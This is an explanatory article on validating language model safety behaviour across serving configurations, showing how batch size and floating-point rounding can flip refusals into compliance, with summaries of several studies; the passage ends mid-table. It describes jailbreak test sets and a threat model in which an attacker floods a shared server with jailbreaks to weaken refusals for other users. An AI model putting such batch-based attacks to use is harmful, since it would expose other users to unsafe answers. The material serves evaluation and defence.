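# Validating language model safety behaviour across batch and inference settings before release

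## What is being validated, and why is one test configuration not enough?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before releasing one, a developer normally runs it on sets of prompts to test its safety behaviour, which is how it responds when harm is at stake. These tests check whether the model refuses to help with a crime, answers a harmless question that only sounds alarming, tells the truth and avoids stereotypes. Nobody can observe before release how the model will respond to the public, so developers have to rely on the test results instead.

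A trained model runs inside a serving configuration, which is everything besides the model and the user's message that shapes a response: the software, the hardware, the numerical format, the number of requests the machine processes together, the sampling settings, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). A test rig and a live service can differ in any of these. Validation across configurations means checking whether a result from one holds in the other.

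A model's safety results can differ widely between configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for the bare model with no system prompt and for the same model on the company's chat service, claude.ai, with a near-final version of its production system prompt. On harmful requests in seven languages, the share of harmless responses was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on claude.ai, so failures fell from about 53 in a thousand to about 5. Refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The bare model ranked last of five Claude models, but on claude.ai it was only 0.01 percentage points behind the best of four. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the safety instructions in the system prompt, so the comparison is not evidence about batching, but the bare model's results alone would have given a misleading picture of the product.

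It can be sensible to test a model in a configuration that customers will never use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives safety results for the model without the system-level safeguards used in production, because OpenAI wants the underlying behaviour to meet its standard unaided. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI also revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured.

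### From a prompt to a response

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a single character. To add the next token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which *u* is a token's logit and *β* is a setting called the temperature:

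$$\Pr(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\beta)}$$

An invented example shows what temperature does. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour is away and the shed is padlocked. How do I get the lock off without a key?" The two highest-scoring first tokens for the model's response are "Sorry", with a logit of 12.0, and "Sure", with 11.9. All the others score low enough to ignore. At temperature 1, the software picks "Sorry" about 52.5% of the time and "Sure" 47.5%. At 0.1 the split is 73 to 27, and at 0.01 it picks "Sorry" almost always. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting the software skips random sampling and always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

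Testers like greedy decoding because it removes the randomness of sampling. But it always picks the highest-scoring token, however narrow the lead, so a small change in the scores can change the output. Suppose the first token of a response is either "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sure" has a 47.5% chance at temperature 1. If something raised the logit of "Sure" by 0.2, that chance would rise to 52.5%, which hardly anyone would notice. Under greedy decoding, the same change would switch the first token from "Sorry" to "Sure" every time. The difference then grows, since each token depends on the ones before it, and a response that opens with "Sure" tends to go on to comply with the request.

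The software around the model matters as much. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. The software splits the prompt into tokens, attaches the sampling settings and places the request in a waiting queue. A scheduler picks the requests that will run in the next step. The model processes them together in one forward pass, which produces logits for each request's next token. The software chooses a token for each request, adds it to that request's text and checks whether to stop, for instance because the model has produced its end marker or reached a length limit. Otherwise, the request stays active and the loop repeats from the scheduling step.

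During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, or in a few large chunks if the prompt is long. During decoding, it then generates the response one token per pass. A 300-token response therefore takes roughly 300 passes, and the scheduler can batch the request with different requests on each pass.

### Why servers group requests

Decoding for one user at a time is inefficient. As Gordic explains, the processor has to load all the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, to compute a single token. If eight users are waiting, loading the weights once can serve all eight. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) describes batching as combining several requests into a single forward pass so that they share the overhead. The number of requests in that pass is the batch size. Operators normally set a maximum, and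 the actual size depends on traffic.

Under the older method, the server processed a fixed group of requests until the slowest one had finished. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* describes how this leaves the processor idle between groups and how continuous batching fixes the problem. At every generation step, the scheduler checks for finished requests and immediately replaces them with waiting ones. The serving system Orca introduced the method in 2022, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) calls it the standard in all modern serving systems.

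The textbook's example shows how a batch can change during a single response. Two requests start together, and a third joins them two steps later. Then the second finishes just as a fourth and a fifth arrive, so the fourth takes the free place and the fifth has to wait. The first request has now run at batch sizes of two and three and has shared the batch with three other requests. The batch composition is the set of requests in the batch, and the user can neither see nor choose it.

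Mathematically, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, as the textbook states, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services do not give repeatable answers at temperature 0, and neither do open-source serving programs on a user's own machine. Thinking Machines, which published the report, traces this mainly to batch size, which changes with the load on the server and slightly alters how the hardware rounds its sums. This happens even though, as Gordic notes, the software restricts each sequence to its own tokens, so nothing a stranger types can leak into the shed conversation. Processing the same set of requests together again would give the same results, but a single user controls only one request in the set.

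### Three meanings of "batch"

The word has two other common uses, and mixing them up leads to tests of the wrong thing.

"Batch" can refer to an offline job, in which someone submits a file of prompts together and collects the results later. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives large-scale document processing and overnight analytics as examples, and PyTorch's *vLLM* lists "offline batch inference" beside live traffic among the program's uses. In this sense, "batch" describes how the work arrives and how long it can wait. The server still has to group the prompts for processing, and the groups can be any size. Safety test suites often run as jobs of this kind, with a thousand prompts queued at once and no outside traffic, or they run one prompt at a time in a simple loop, and neither pattern closely resembles the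 traffic on a busy public service.

People also use "batching" to mean putting several questions in one prompt, which saves on requests. This changes the model's input, because the model reads the other questions while answering each one. A harmful question may well get a different response among nine innocent ones than it would alone, for reasons unrelated to hardware. Putting ten safety questions in one prompt is therefore a different test, and it doesn't show how batching on the server affects responses.

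From here on, "batch" without further comment means the requests that a server groups into one computation.

### The assumption that results carry over

A developer who tests prompts one at a time and then serves them in batches assumes that a refusal measured for a single request is evidence about the same prompt under the live service's batch conditions. This assumption is seldom written down, but Kadadekar (2026) states it explicitly in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. Kadadekar proposes treating batch size and scheduling like the treatment in an experiment, which evaluators either vary on purpose or explicitly rule out.

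For most prompts the assumption is probably harmless. If "Sorry" scores five points higher than "Sure", a change in the second decimal place will not reverse their order. The assumption is risky for boundary prompts, where the model is nearly undecided between two kinds of response, such as the padlock question with its gap of 0.1. Suppose the tester sends that question alone at temperature 0 and gets a refusal. The result is accurate for that configuration, and a hundred repetitions under the same conditions would give the same one. In service, the question shares a batch with eleven others, the scores shift very slightly, and the user gets instructions for removing a padlock.

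That change is a flip, meaning that the same prompt receives different labels in two configurations, here "refusal" in one and "compliance" in the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes, and the output change rate is the share whose text changes at all. The flip rate is lower, often much lower, because a model can change its wording and still refuse, as when it replaces "I can't help with that" with "I'm unable to assist".

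Average refusal rates are a poor instrument for finding flips. Take 1,000 harmful prompts, again invented, and sort them by what happened in each configuration:

| | Refused in service | Answered in service |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when tested alone | 870 | 30 |
| Answered when tested alone | 30 | 70 |

The refusal rate is 90% in both configurations, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But 60 prompts flipped, a flip rate of 6%, and 30 of them are harmful requests that the model refused in the test and answered in service. The 30 new refusals do not offset these failures, because they involve other prompts and probably other users. The tester has to pair the results by prompt to detect the flips.

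Flips in both directions occur in real data. In a comparison across 15 models, Kadadekar found 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so a net count would have shown 78 changes instead of 240. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, studied small open models for a workshop paper and expressly makes no claim about very large models or about decoding with random sampling. The results show that averages can hide flips in practice, but not how often this happens in large commercial services.

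### The main kinds of test set

Which flips count as dangerous depends on the prompts. Four public test sets recur in this literature:

- AdvBench contains harmful instructions, which a safe model should refuse.
- XSTest checks for over-refusal, using harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones (how to "kill" a computer process, for example).
- TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people would give a false answer out of a common misconception.
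- BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, asks about people from different social groups and shows whether the answers lean on stereotypes.

On AdvBench, the worrying change is from refusal to compliance, while on XSTest's harmless prompts it is from compliance to refusal. A server setting that made a model more cautious overall would therefore look like an improvement on AdvBench and a fault on XSTest's harmless prompts. Models mostly don't refuse TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, but their answers can change from true to false or from neutral to biased.

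Testers also need capability controls, which are ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions with no safety content, run in the same configurations. If the answers to these change as often as the refusals do, the configuration is affecting the model's output in general, not safety behaviour in particular. Which questions count as controls is partly a matter of choice. Kadadekar includes TruthfulQA among them, but a tester who regards truthfulness as safety behaviour would count it as a safety test, and the same changed answers would then give a different ratio of safety changes to capability changes.

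## How can batch size change an answer when the prompt and model stay the same?

Sharing a batch can shift a model's scores slightly, as assumed in the padlock example, because the processor has to round many of the sums it computes. The rounding error depends on the order in which the processor adds the numbers, and the software picks that order based partly on batch size.

### Why the order of addition matters

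Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent for the scale. Thinking Machines gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but only three digits fit, so the computer stores 1,250 and the rest is lost. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions:

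- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 is so small compared with 1e20 that rounding removes it before the subtraction. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that the grouping does not change the result, but floating-point addition is not.

Language models rarely add numbers of such different sizes, but they often work with very few digits. A common choice is bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The order changes the result in bfloat16 but not in FP32. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two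 small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up when 1.0 is added. If each small number is added to 1.0 separately, the total rounds back to 1.0 each time, because each is less than half the gap.

### Where batch size comes in

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. A kernel is a GPU routine for a single operation, and programmers write kernels to keep as many cores busy as possible. The best way to do that depends on how much work there is.

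With a large batch there is plenty. Each core can take one request's numbers and add them up from start to finish. With a single request, that method would leave most of the cores idle, so it can be faster to cut one long sum into pieces, give each piece to a different core and then add the partial totals. The numbers are the same but the grouping is different, and so is the rounding. Thinking Machines identifies three operations in which this happens:

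- **Normalization** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, and to do so it needs the sum of their squares. In a large batch each core can handle whole tokens. In a small one, several cores may share a token.
- **Matrix multiplication** combines those lists with the model's weights, and every number in the result is a long sum of products. The kernel normally cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to one core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, in tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64 tiles, too few to fill the GPU. A kernel can then divide the sums themselves, a method known as split-K after the letter that engineers use for the length of the sum. The fastest hardware instructions for very small batches may also add in a different order from those for large ones.
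- **Attention** is the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, and it involves sums over all of them. During decoding each request has only one new token to process, so with few requests the kernel often has to split the earlier tokens among cores. Some software chooses the size of the pieces according to how many it needs to fill the GPU.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) checked which standard kernels give results that depend on batch size. The usual kernels for matrix multiplication and normalization do, though a request's position within the batch makes no difference. One popular attention kernel is unaffected as long as splitting is off. They also point out that values from other requests never enter a token's own sums. In an ordinary model, the answer to the padlock question can therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch and how much work they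 add, but not on whether they are about recipes or legal contracts.

Studies have reached different results on whether larger batches cause larger shifts, so testers can't assume that testing only the largest batch is enough. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models at batch sizes from 2 to 16 and found that token probabilities varied more as batches grew. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in smaller batches, over a range of 8 to 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared batches of 2 to 64 with a request running alone and found that the typical shift hardly changed with batch size. Their figures for 16, 32 and 64 were identical, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. The experiments differed in hardware, models and what they counted as variation,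 so none of them settles whether larger batches generally cause larger shifts.

A test can also miss the effect if it covers too few sequence lengths or batch sizes. With one small model on one type of GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no shifts for sequences of 512 tokens at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For sequences of 384 tokens, they found none at batch size 32, but at batch sizes of 8 and 16 the gap between the two leading logits shifted at about 54% of positions.

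### Repeatable for the server, unpredictable for the user

Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same result each time, down to the last bit. Thinking Machines uses this to show that a popular explanation for varying answers at temperature 0 is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results in the order they arrive. Some kernels do add results this way, using an operation called an "atomic add", but a typical forward pass doesn't use them.

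No step of the calculation is random, so the same batch gives the same outputs every time. Answers vary because the batch size changes with the server's load. A user who can't see the load may mistake this variation for randomness.

Because the popular explanation is mostly wrong, a tester has to change the batch to expose unstable answers. Sending the same prompt alone over and over would be enough if that explanation were right.

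Some serving software can change an answer even when the batch size stays the same. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) customises a model by adding a small set of extra weights, and *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) tests kernels for those weights on 64 prompts. With an atomic-add kernel, about 37% of outputs changed between repetitions even at batch size 1. A kernel with a fixed order of addition made outputs repeatable at every fixed batch size, but about 39% of them still differed when the batch size went from 1 to 16, 32 or 64. Testing such a system therefore requires repeating prompts at one batch size and comparing outputs between sizes.

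Thinking Machines measured the effect in Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, by giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the responses.

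Thinking Machines then repeated the run with batch-invariant kernels, which keep the same order of addition at any batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences, but weak evidence about how often such differences occur, since it covers one prompt and one model. Changed text also doesn't always matter. At the first split, both versions are true because Queens is part of New York City.

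### A near-tie, worked through

Take the padlock question again, with scores that bfloat16 can store. Between 8 and 16 the format has 128 evenly spaced steps, so neighbouring values are 8/128 = 0.0625 apart. Suppose that when the question runs alone, "Sorry" scores 12.0625 and "Sure" scores 12.0, one step lower. In a batch the sums round differently, and each score moves by a single step in the unlucky direction:

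| | Alone | In a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "Sorry" | 12.0625 | 12.0 |
| Score for "Sure" | 12.0 | 12.0625 |
| Probability of "Sorry" at temperature 1 | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Greedy choice | "Sorry" | "Sure" |

The model's preference has barely moved, but under greedy decoding the first word of the response changes from a refusal to an agreement.

The numbers in the padlock example are invented, but the step size is real and shifts of this size do occur. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on the same sequences twice alone and once in a batch of 32. They recorded the gap between the two highest logits at each of 32,640 positions. The gaps were identical in both solo runs. In the batch, about half of the gaps stayed exactly the same, because the error was too small to reach the next storable number. The smallest change among the rest was 0.0625,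 and 99.9% of the changes were 0.375 or less. A change of 0.125 would reverse the order in the padlock example, from 0.0625 in favour of "Sorry" to 0.0625 against, and that is well within the measured range.

The top token changed at 320 of the positions, or about 1%. In a similar run using a finer 16-bit format, it changed at 62 positions, all of them among the 4.3% where the gap was below 0.05.

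Fu and colleagues looked at the same pattern through probabilities. They ran each test 50 times and found that logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely. The probabilities, though, varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. The formula that turns logits into probabilities explains this. For two candidates with logits *a* and *b*, at temperature 1, it gives the first a probability of

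$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

A shift of 0.125 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, but one of 99% by only about 0.1 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that testers may be able to estimate how sensitive a response is from the token probabilities of a single run.

### How one token changes the rest

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed the chosen token at just 0.3% to 1.3% of decoding steps. It tested five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on sets of maths and programming problems. The count includes only the steps before a response first departed from its reference version, because after that point the model is continuing a different text. In the four general-purpose models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates.

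Even if a change is unlikely at any one token, it can be likely somewhere in a long response. If every step carried an independent 0.5% risk, a 20-token reply would have roughly a 10% chance of changing somewhere, and a 300-token reply a 78% chance. The real risk varies widely from step to step, as the near-ties show, so these figures only illustrate how it accumulates.

Chu and colleagues found no build-up of small errors as the model writes, although Yuan and colleagues describe one. They compared the intermediate results that the model stores for each token with those from a batch-invariant run. The difference stayed flat up to the step where the token changed, then jumped, by a factor of more than 40 in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that long responses are more fragile because they contain more near-ties, rather than because errors gradually accumulate.

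Once two answers to the same prompt differ, they seldom match again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then at a load of six requests per second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens. This count measures wording, not meaning, and compares tokens position by position, so it would treat a sentence that had only shifted by one word as different.

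Whether the final answer changes too depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). In bfloat16, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

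That figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, so the best and worst must have been at least 17 points apart. The configurations differed in GPU type and GPU count as well as batch size, so the figure can't be attributed to batching alone. AIME'24 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. More than 90% of its responses there diverged at some stage, but most of those differences in text did not change the score.

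Response length seems to matter a good deal. On AIME'24, the two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations of under 2 points. Their responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models. In two responses to the same question, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. A reasoning model's response can contain many such close choices before the answer.

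Later measurements are consistent with this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares scores for the same instruction and questions across runs on servers with heavy, varying loads. On short classification tasks, the score changed for at most 0.7% to 1.5% of questions between any two runs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models solve in several written steps, it changed for up to 9.8%. Overall accuracy on GSM8K ranged only from 61.0% to 64.3%, because many of the changes cancelled out.

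These scores are all for maths, programming or classification, and they can't be applied directly to refusals. A model's first few words often determine whether it refuses or complies, so most token changes probably come too late to change the outcome. A near-tie at the very start, as in the padlock example, is a greater risk. Reasoning models may be more exposed because they can generate a long passage of reasoning before they refuse or comply.

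### Models that choose between experts

Mixture-of-experts models have a second kind of near-tie. Many of their layers hold a set of smaller networks called experts, and a component called the router scores the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. If the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring expert left out have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. A dense model, which has no experts, makes no such selection, so a small error stays small until the final choice of token.

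*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B by passing the same text through two software systems, one for serving and one for training. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The mismatch between the two systems' token probabilities was more than twice that of a dense model from the same family. Forcing the training system to reuse the serving system's choice of experts halved the mismatch, bringing it almost to the dense model's level. The result shows that routing amplifies small numerical differences, but those differences came from a change of software, and a change of batch size could well have a smaller effect.

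*MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that near-ties rose with the number of experts, from 2.7% of routing decisions with 8 experts to 23.3% with 64, measured early in training with model size held constant. However, the final differences in the models' predictions hardly grew. Many small experts seem to be nearly interchangeable, so choosing a different one often leads to much the same output.

Few studies directly compare dense and mixture-of-experts models under batching. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt under five batch conditions and first found two distinct responses from a dense model and four from a mixture-of-experts model. When Verma repeated the experiment five times, the counts fell to one for the dense model and two for the mixture-of-experts model, so a single striking result shouldn't be relied on alone. A larger dense model also gave two, and gpt-oss-20b,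 a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, averaged 3.8. The mixture-of-experts models were therefore at least as sensitive as the dense ones, but the models differed in size and design, and Verma didn't record which experts each one used.

Routing can also make an answer depend on the content of other people's requests, which rounding alone does not do. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert may take at once. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, explain that tokens from different requests then compete for places, so the output is fixed only for the batch as a whole. If other requests fill an expert, a token from the padlock question may have to do without it. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes another method, which guarantees each token its top-ranked experts and then, to save time, fills the remaining places with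 experts already in use for the batch. On a server that uses either method, a tester has to vary the content of the neighbouring requests as well as their number.

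## How often does batching change safety behaviour?

The measurements described so far mostly covered changes in tokens and wording, and maths scores. Almost all the direct evidence on safety labels comes from a May 2026 workshop paper by Kadadekar. Three of its studies (A, B and C) measure how often batching changes the labels, and a fourth covers preventing the changes. Batching rarely changes safety labels in small open models. Between 0% and 2.4% of labels changed, depending on the model, and most of the apparent changes in Study A turned out to be scoring errors when a reviewer read them.

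Much of the detail appears only in self-published technical reports from the same project, which sometimes disagree with the paper or with each other.

All three studies run each prompt alone, run it again in a batch, and compare the labels. Studies A and B use batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, while Study C uses only batches of 8. All three use greedy decoding and cap responses at 256 tokens. The safety prompts come from AdvBench, TruthfulQA, BBQ and a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to stop a model from refusing. The capability controls come from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Software labels refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A safety flip on AdvBench or a jailbreak is therefore a change between refusing and complying, but on TruthfulQA or BBQ it is a change in a truthfulness or bias score.

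### Study A: three small models

Study A tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored 31,410 responses, each from one model to one prompt under one condition. That total includes side experiments on compressed models and on neighbouring requests, so the batch-size test itself was smaller. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. If Study A used as many prompts per model as Study B did (468 for safety and 485 for capability), about 36 safety labels changed in 7,020 comparisons and about 10 capability labels changed in 7,275.

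This result initially suggested that safety behaviour is more fragile than knowledge. A smaller rerun found a similar ratio, but it isn't independent confirmation because it reused prompts from the original set. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) gives rates of 1.68% for safety (27 of 1,605) and 0.42% for capability (5 of 1,200), again a ratio of about four to one. The rerun used 187 prompts per model, chosen partly because they had scored near a boundary or had already flipped, so a higher rate was to be expected.

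The manual review had a larger effect. A single reviewer read 63 candidate changes and judged 17 genuine, which lowered Kadadekar's estimate for the full set to about 0.16%. The paper doesn't show the denominator for that figure, and it gives no corrected rate for capability. The corrected safety rate is close to the uncorrected capability rate of 0.14%, so scoring errors could explain most of the original gap between safety and capability.

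#### Synchronized requests and true batching

Testing a batch size of 8 is difficult because the scheduler determines which requests run together. Study A mainly used synchronized requests, where the test program sends eight requests at the same moment and relies on the server to group them. If one arrives slightly late, the server may start with seven.

If safety flips appeared only with synchronized requests, they might come from timing rather than from batching itself. In true batching, the program sends all eight prompts as a list in a single call, so none can arrive late. Study A found safety flips in 0.80% of cases with true batching, and the labels from true batching and synchronized requests agreed 99.4% of the time.

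That agreement is weak evidence that the two methods flip the same prompts, because flips are so rare that they could flip entirely different prompts and still agree on nearly every label. Study B repeated the comparison with seven models, and Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the overlap. True batching flipped 45 of 6,300 labels (0.71%), counting safety and capability together. Synchronized requests at the same batch sizes flipped about 0.60%. With no overlap, the two methods would have agreed on about 98.7% of labels. They agreed on 99.45%, which suggests that a little over half of the flips were on the same prompts.

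This is rough because the synchronized rate comes from a larger set of prompts, but it supports the idea that batching causes flips however the requests arrive. It also means that a tester who uses only one method will probably miss some prompts that would flip under the other.

### Study B: 15 models

Study B tested whether Study A's pattern would hold for other models. It began with seven models of 1.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, including the three from Study A, and later added eight more of 0.4 to 3 billion. Each model answered the same 468 safety prompts and 485 capability prompts at every batch size.

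| Models | Safety labels changed | Capability labels changed | Safety rate ÷ capability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Eight added later | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

Safety labels changed more often than capability labels in the first seven models but less often in the next eight. Across all 15, the two rates were nearly equal, so Kadadekar dropped the claim that safety behaviour is generally more fragile than capability.

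The ratio depends heavily on which models are included. Phi-3.5-mini accounted for 45 of the 79 capability flips in the first seven models, and without it the ratio would be about 2.4. Qwen2.5-1.5B had 23 safety flips and only 2 capability flips, and leaving it out instead would lower the ratio to about 1.1.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety. Kadadekar's paper treats TruthfulQA as a capability control, but the technical reports behind the figures count it as safety. Judging from the flip rates for each test set, about 47 of the 104 safety flips in the first seven models came from TruthfulQA, which supplied 50 of the 468 safety prompts. Without those prompts, the safety flip rate would fall from 0.63% to about 0.39%, below the capability rate of 0.47%. The early evidence that batching affects safety more than capability therefore came largely from truthfulness questions.

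#### Differences between models

Individual models varied much more than the averages. The highest safety flip rate was 2.39%, for phi-2, followed by SmolLM3-3B at 1.54% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B at 1.24%. Eight of the 15 models were below 0.5%, and TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat had no flips. The best warning sign of safety flips was how often a model's text changed between batch sizes, whether or not its label changed too.

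A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is safe or that its refusals are stable, because a model that rarely refuses has few refusals for batching to change. SmolLM2-1.7B had a flip rate of only 0.38%, but it refused none of the jailbreak set's direct requests when it ran alone.

Whether prompts were batched mattered more than the size of the batch. Across the first seven models, 19 of 3,276 safety labels changed at batch size 2, 28 at batch size 4, and 19 at each of 8, 16 and 32. Banterhearts Research Lab found no size at which the number of changes jumped. This is some reassurance for operators who want larger batches, although the test stopped at 32. Keeping batches small would not have prevented the changes.

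#### How balancing the models overturned an earlier claim

Study B also looked for a link with alignment method, the training used to make a model helpful and safe. It grouped the models by four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good example answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people are predicted to prefer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.
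- Distillation trains a model to imitate a larger one.

In the first seven models, the flip rate seemed to be linked to the training method. SFT had the highest rate, 1.11%, and DPO and distillation had the lowest, 0.38%. A standard statistical test gave *p* = 0.008, so differences this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the method had no effect.

But that set had four RLHF models and only one model for each of the other training methods. The SFT result came from Phi-3.5-mini alone, so the effect of the training could not be separated from that model's other characteristics. The test also treated 16,380 responses as independent observations, though they came from only seven models.

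Banterhearts Research Lab chose the eight additional models to fill these gaps, giving four models each for RLHF, SFT and DPO and three for distillation. The new SFT models scored 2.39%, 0.17% and 0.00%, so SFT alone now covered the full range from most to least fragile. With each model counted once, the apparent link disappeared (*p* = 0.94).

Fifteen models are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result shows that a developer can't skip the test just because a model was trained with a supposedly robust method.

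### The three larger models

The pooled figures for 15 models leave out three larger ones, which Banterhearts Research Lab tested separately:

| Model | Parameters | Safety labels changed | Capability labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 7.2 billion | 0.26% | 0.24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 0.47% | 0.29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 0.30% | 0.18% |

The average safety rate was 0.34%, about half that of the first seven models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell as model size increased, from 0.98% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.68% at 3 billion, 0.47% at 7.6 billion and 0.30% at 14.8 billion.

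The evidence for extending that trend to much larger models is weak. At 468 prompts and five batch sizes, 0.30% is about seven flips. The 15 smaller models showed the opposite trend, with larger models flipping slightly more often, though it wasn't statistically significant. The rented computing session also disconnected, so two of the five planned models never ran and the raw data for the three larger models that did run were lost. Their figures survive only in saved notebook output, so nobody can rescore the responses.

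### Study C: other requests in the batch

Study C examined whether the content of other requests in the batch affects a model's safety behaviour. If it did, an attacker could flood a shared service with jailbreaks and weaken its refusals to other users without changing their prompts.

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) ran each of 468 safety prompts on the same three models as Study A, first alone and then in a batch with seven other prompts. The other prompts came in four mixes: all harmless, all jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, and prompts that models usually refuse. Including smaller experiments on timing and scheduling, the study produced 14,250 records.

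Average refusal rates barely changed with the other prompts in the batch. Llama-3.2-1B gave between 305 and 307 safe responses to the 468 prompts in every condition. The largest change in any model was a drop of 1.06 percentage points, in Llama-3.2-3B when the other prompts were jailbreaks. Kadadekar reports this as no aggregate effect, with a minimum detectable difference of 4.7 points. That is the smallest true difference the comparison would find 80% of the time, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

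#### Why this null result is weak

The most serious problem is that the server may often not have processed the eight requests in the same batch, even though the test program sent them together. The tester could confirm the intended batch for only 2,466 of 11,151 observations, or 22.1%.

Missing neighbours shrink any measured effect. If jailbreak neighbours lowered the refusal rate by 10 points but were present in only 22.1% of cases, the average would fall by about 2.2 points, well below the 4.7 points the study could reliably detect. If neighbours were present that rarely, the true effect would have to be about 21 points for the study to be likely to detect it. This is the worst case, since some unconfirmed batches probably formed as intended. Responses in the batched conditions took longer on average, so at least some batching took place.

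The claim of no aggregate effect also depends on how the results are grouped. The study tested each model separately, comparing the number of prompts that flipped in each direction. With only two to six flips in each comparison between a prompt alone and in a batch, those tests had little chance of finding anything. Pooling the three models gives a different picture:

| Neighbours | Flips towards unsafe | Flips towards safe | *p* |
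|---|---|---|---|
| Seven harmless prompts | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Seven jailbreaks | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Four harmless, three jailbreaks | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
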